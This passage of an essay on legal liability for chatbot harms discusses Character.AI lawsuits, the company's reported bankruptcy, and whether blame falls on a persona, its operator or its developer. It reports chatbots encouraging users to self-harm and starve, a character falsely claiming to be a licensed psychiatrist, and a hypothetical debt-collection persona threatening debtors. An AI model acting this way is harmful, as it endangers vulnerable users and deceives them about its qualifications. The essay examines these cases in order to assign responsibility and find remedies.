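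The developer and the operator usually know different things. A developer can discover that its models tend to invent facts, but only the letting agency knows that a tenant will stay at home for a plumber. The operator may also be the first to receive complaints. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, a Reuters report on a suit by Kentucky, describes a user telling the company's help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had become aggressive and encouraged suicide. If that is right, the company could not claim after that that such conduct was unimaginable.

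On Character.AI, the company is both developer and operator, but users write the characters. The user who wrote Emilie's description could foresee that she would claim to be a psychiatrist, because it described her as one. The company, unlike that user, could stop every character on the service from claiming a medical licence.

A company that can pay damages now may not be able to later. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it would shut the service down if no suitable buyer came forward. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that in November a judge approved the appointment of an ombudsman to protect users' data. In the United States, bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits for money, though a state can generally go on trying to stop unlawful conduct. An injured family may therefore have a good claim but collect little. That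 is a reason to consider whether others, such as a partner or investor, share the blame, but it doesn't make any of them liable.

### Blaming a persona and correcting one

The main argument against blaming a persona is that it lets people escape responsibility. Clara owns nothing, so the agency would lose only a name if a court ruled against her. Such rulings would also give businesses a reason to hand their riskiest work to a persona. After magistrates convicted HN298 under the name Michael Scott, the senior officers who had approved the deception escaped criticism for decades.

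A business can take every reasonable precaution and its chatbot can still do harm. That may be a good reason to excuse the business, but excusing it doesn't require showing that Clara is to blame. Sometimes nobody is at fault, and then the question is whether the victim or an insurer should bear the loss.

Dealing with the persona makes more sense once somebody has accepted responsibility and wants to prevent a repetition. A fine gives the collection agency a reason to stop the threats, but not a way to do it. If the system threatens debtors only when it writes as Dana, changing the line that makes her a stern debt collector may fix the problem, and would be far cheaper than retraining a model. If the threats continue under other names, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the Assistant or the training.

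Inoculation prompting is a similar remedy if it works by changing what the training implies about the character. Someone who refused on principle to think about the character might not have tried it.

Removing a character can also be enough. In 2025, after a letter from Disney, Character.AI took down chatbots that impersonated characters such as Elsa and Darth Vader. Removing Emilie would work badly. According to Pennsylvania's complaint, the service has more than eighteen million characters, and anyone who searched for a psychiatrist after her removal could have chosen another. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the state wants a court order to stop the company from presenting its chatbots as licensed professionals. The order would be addressed to the company, but to obey it the company would have to change what its characters say.
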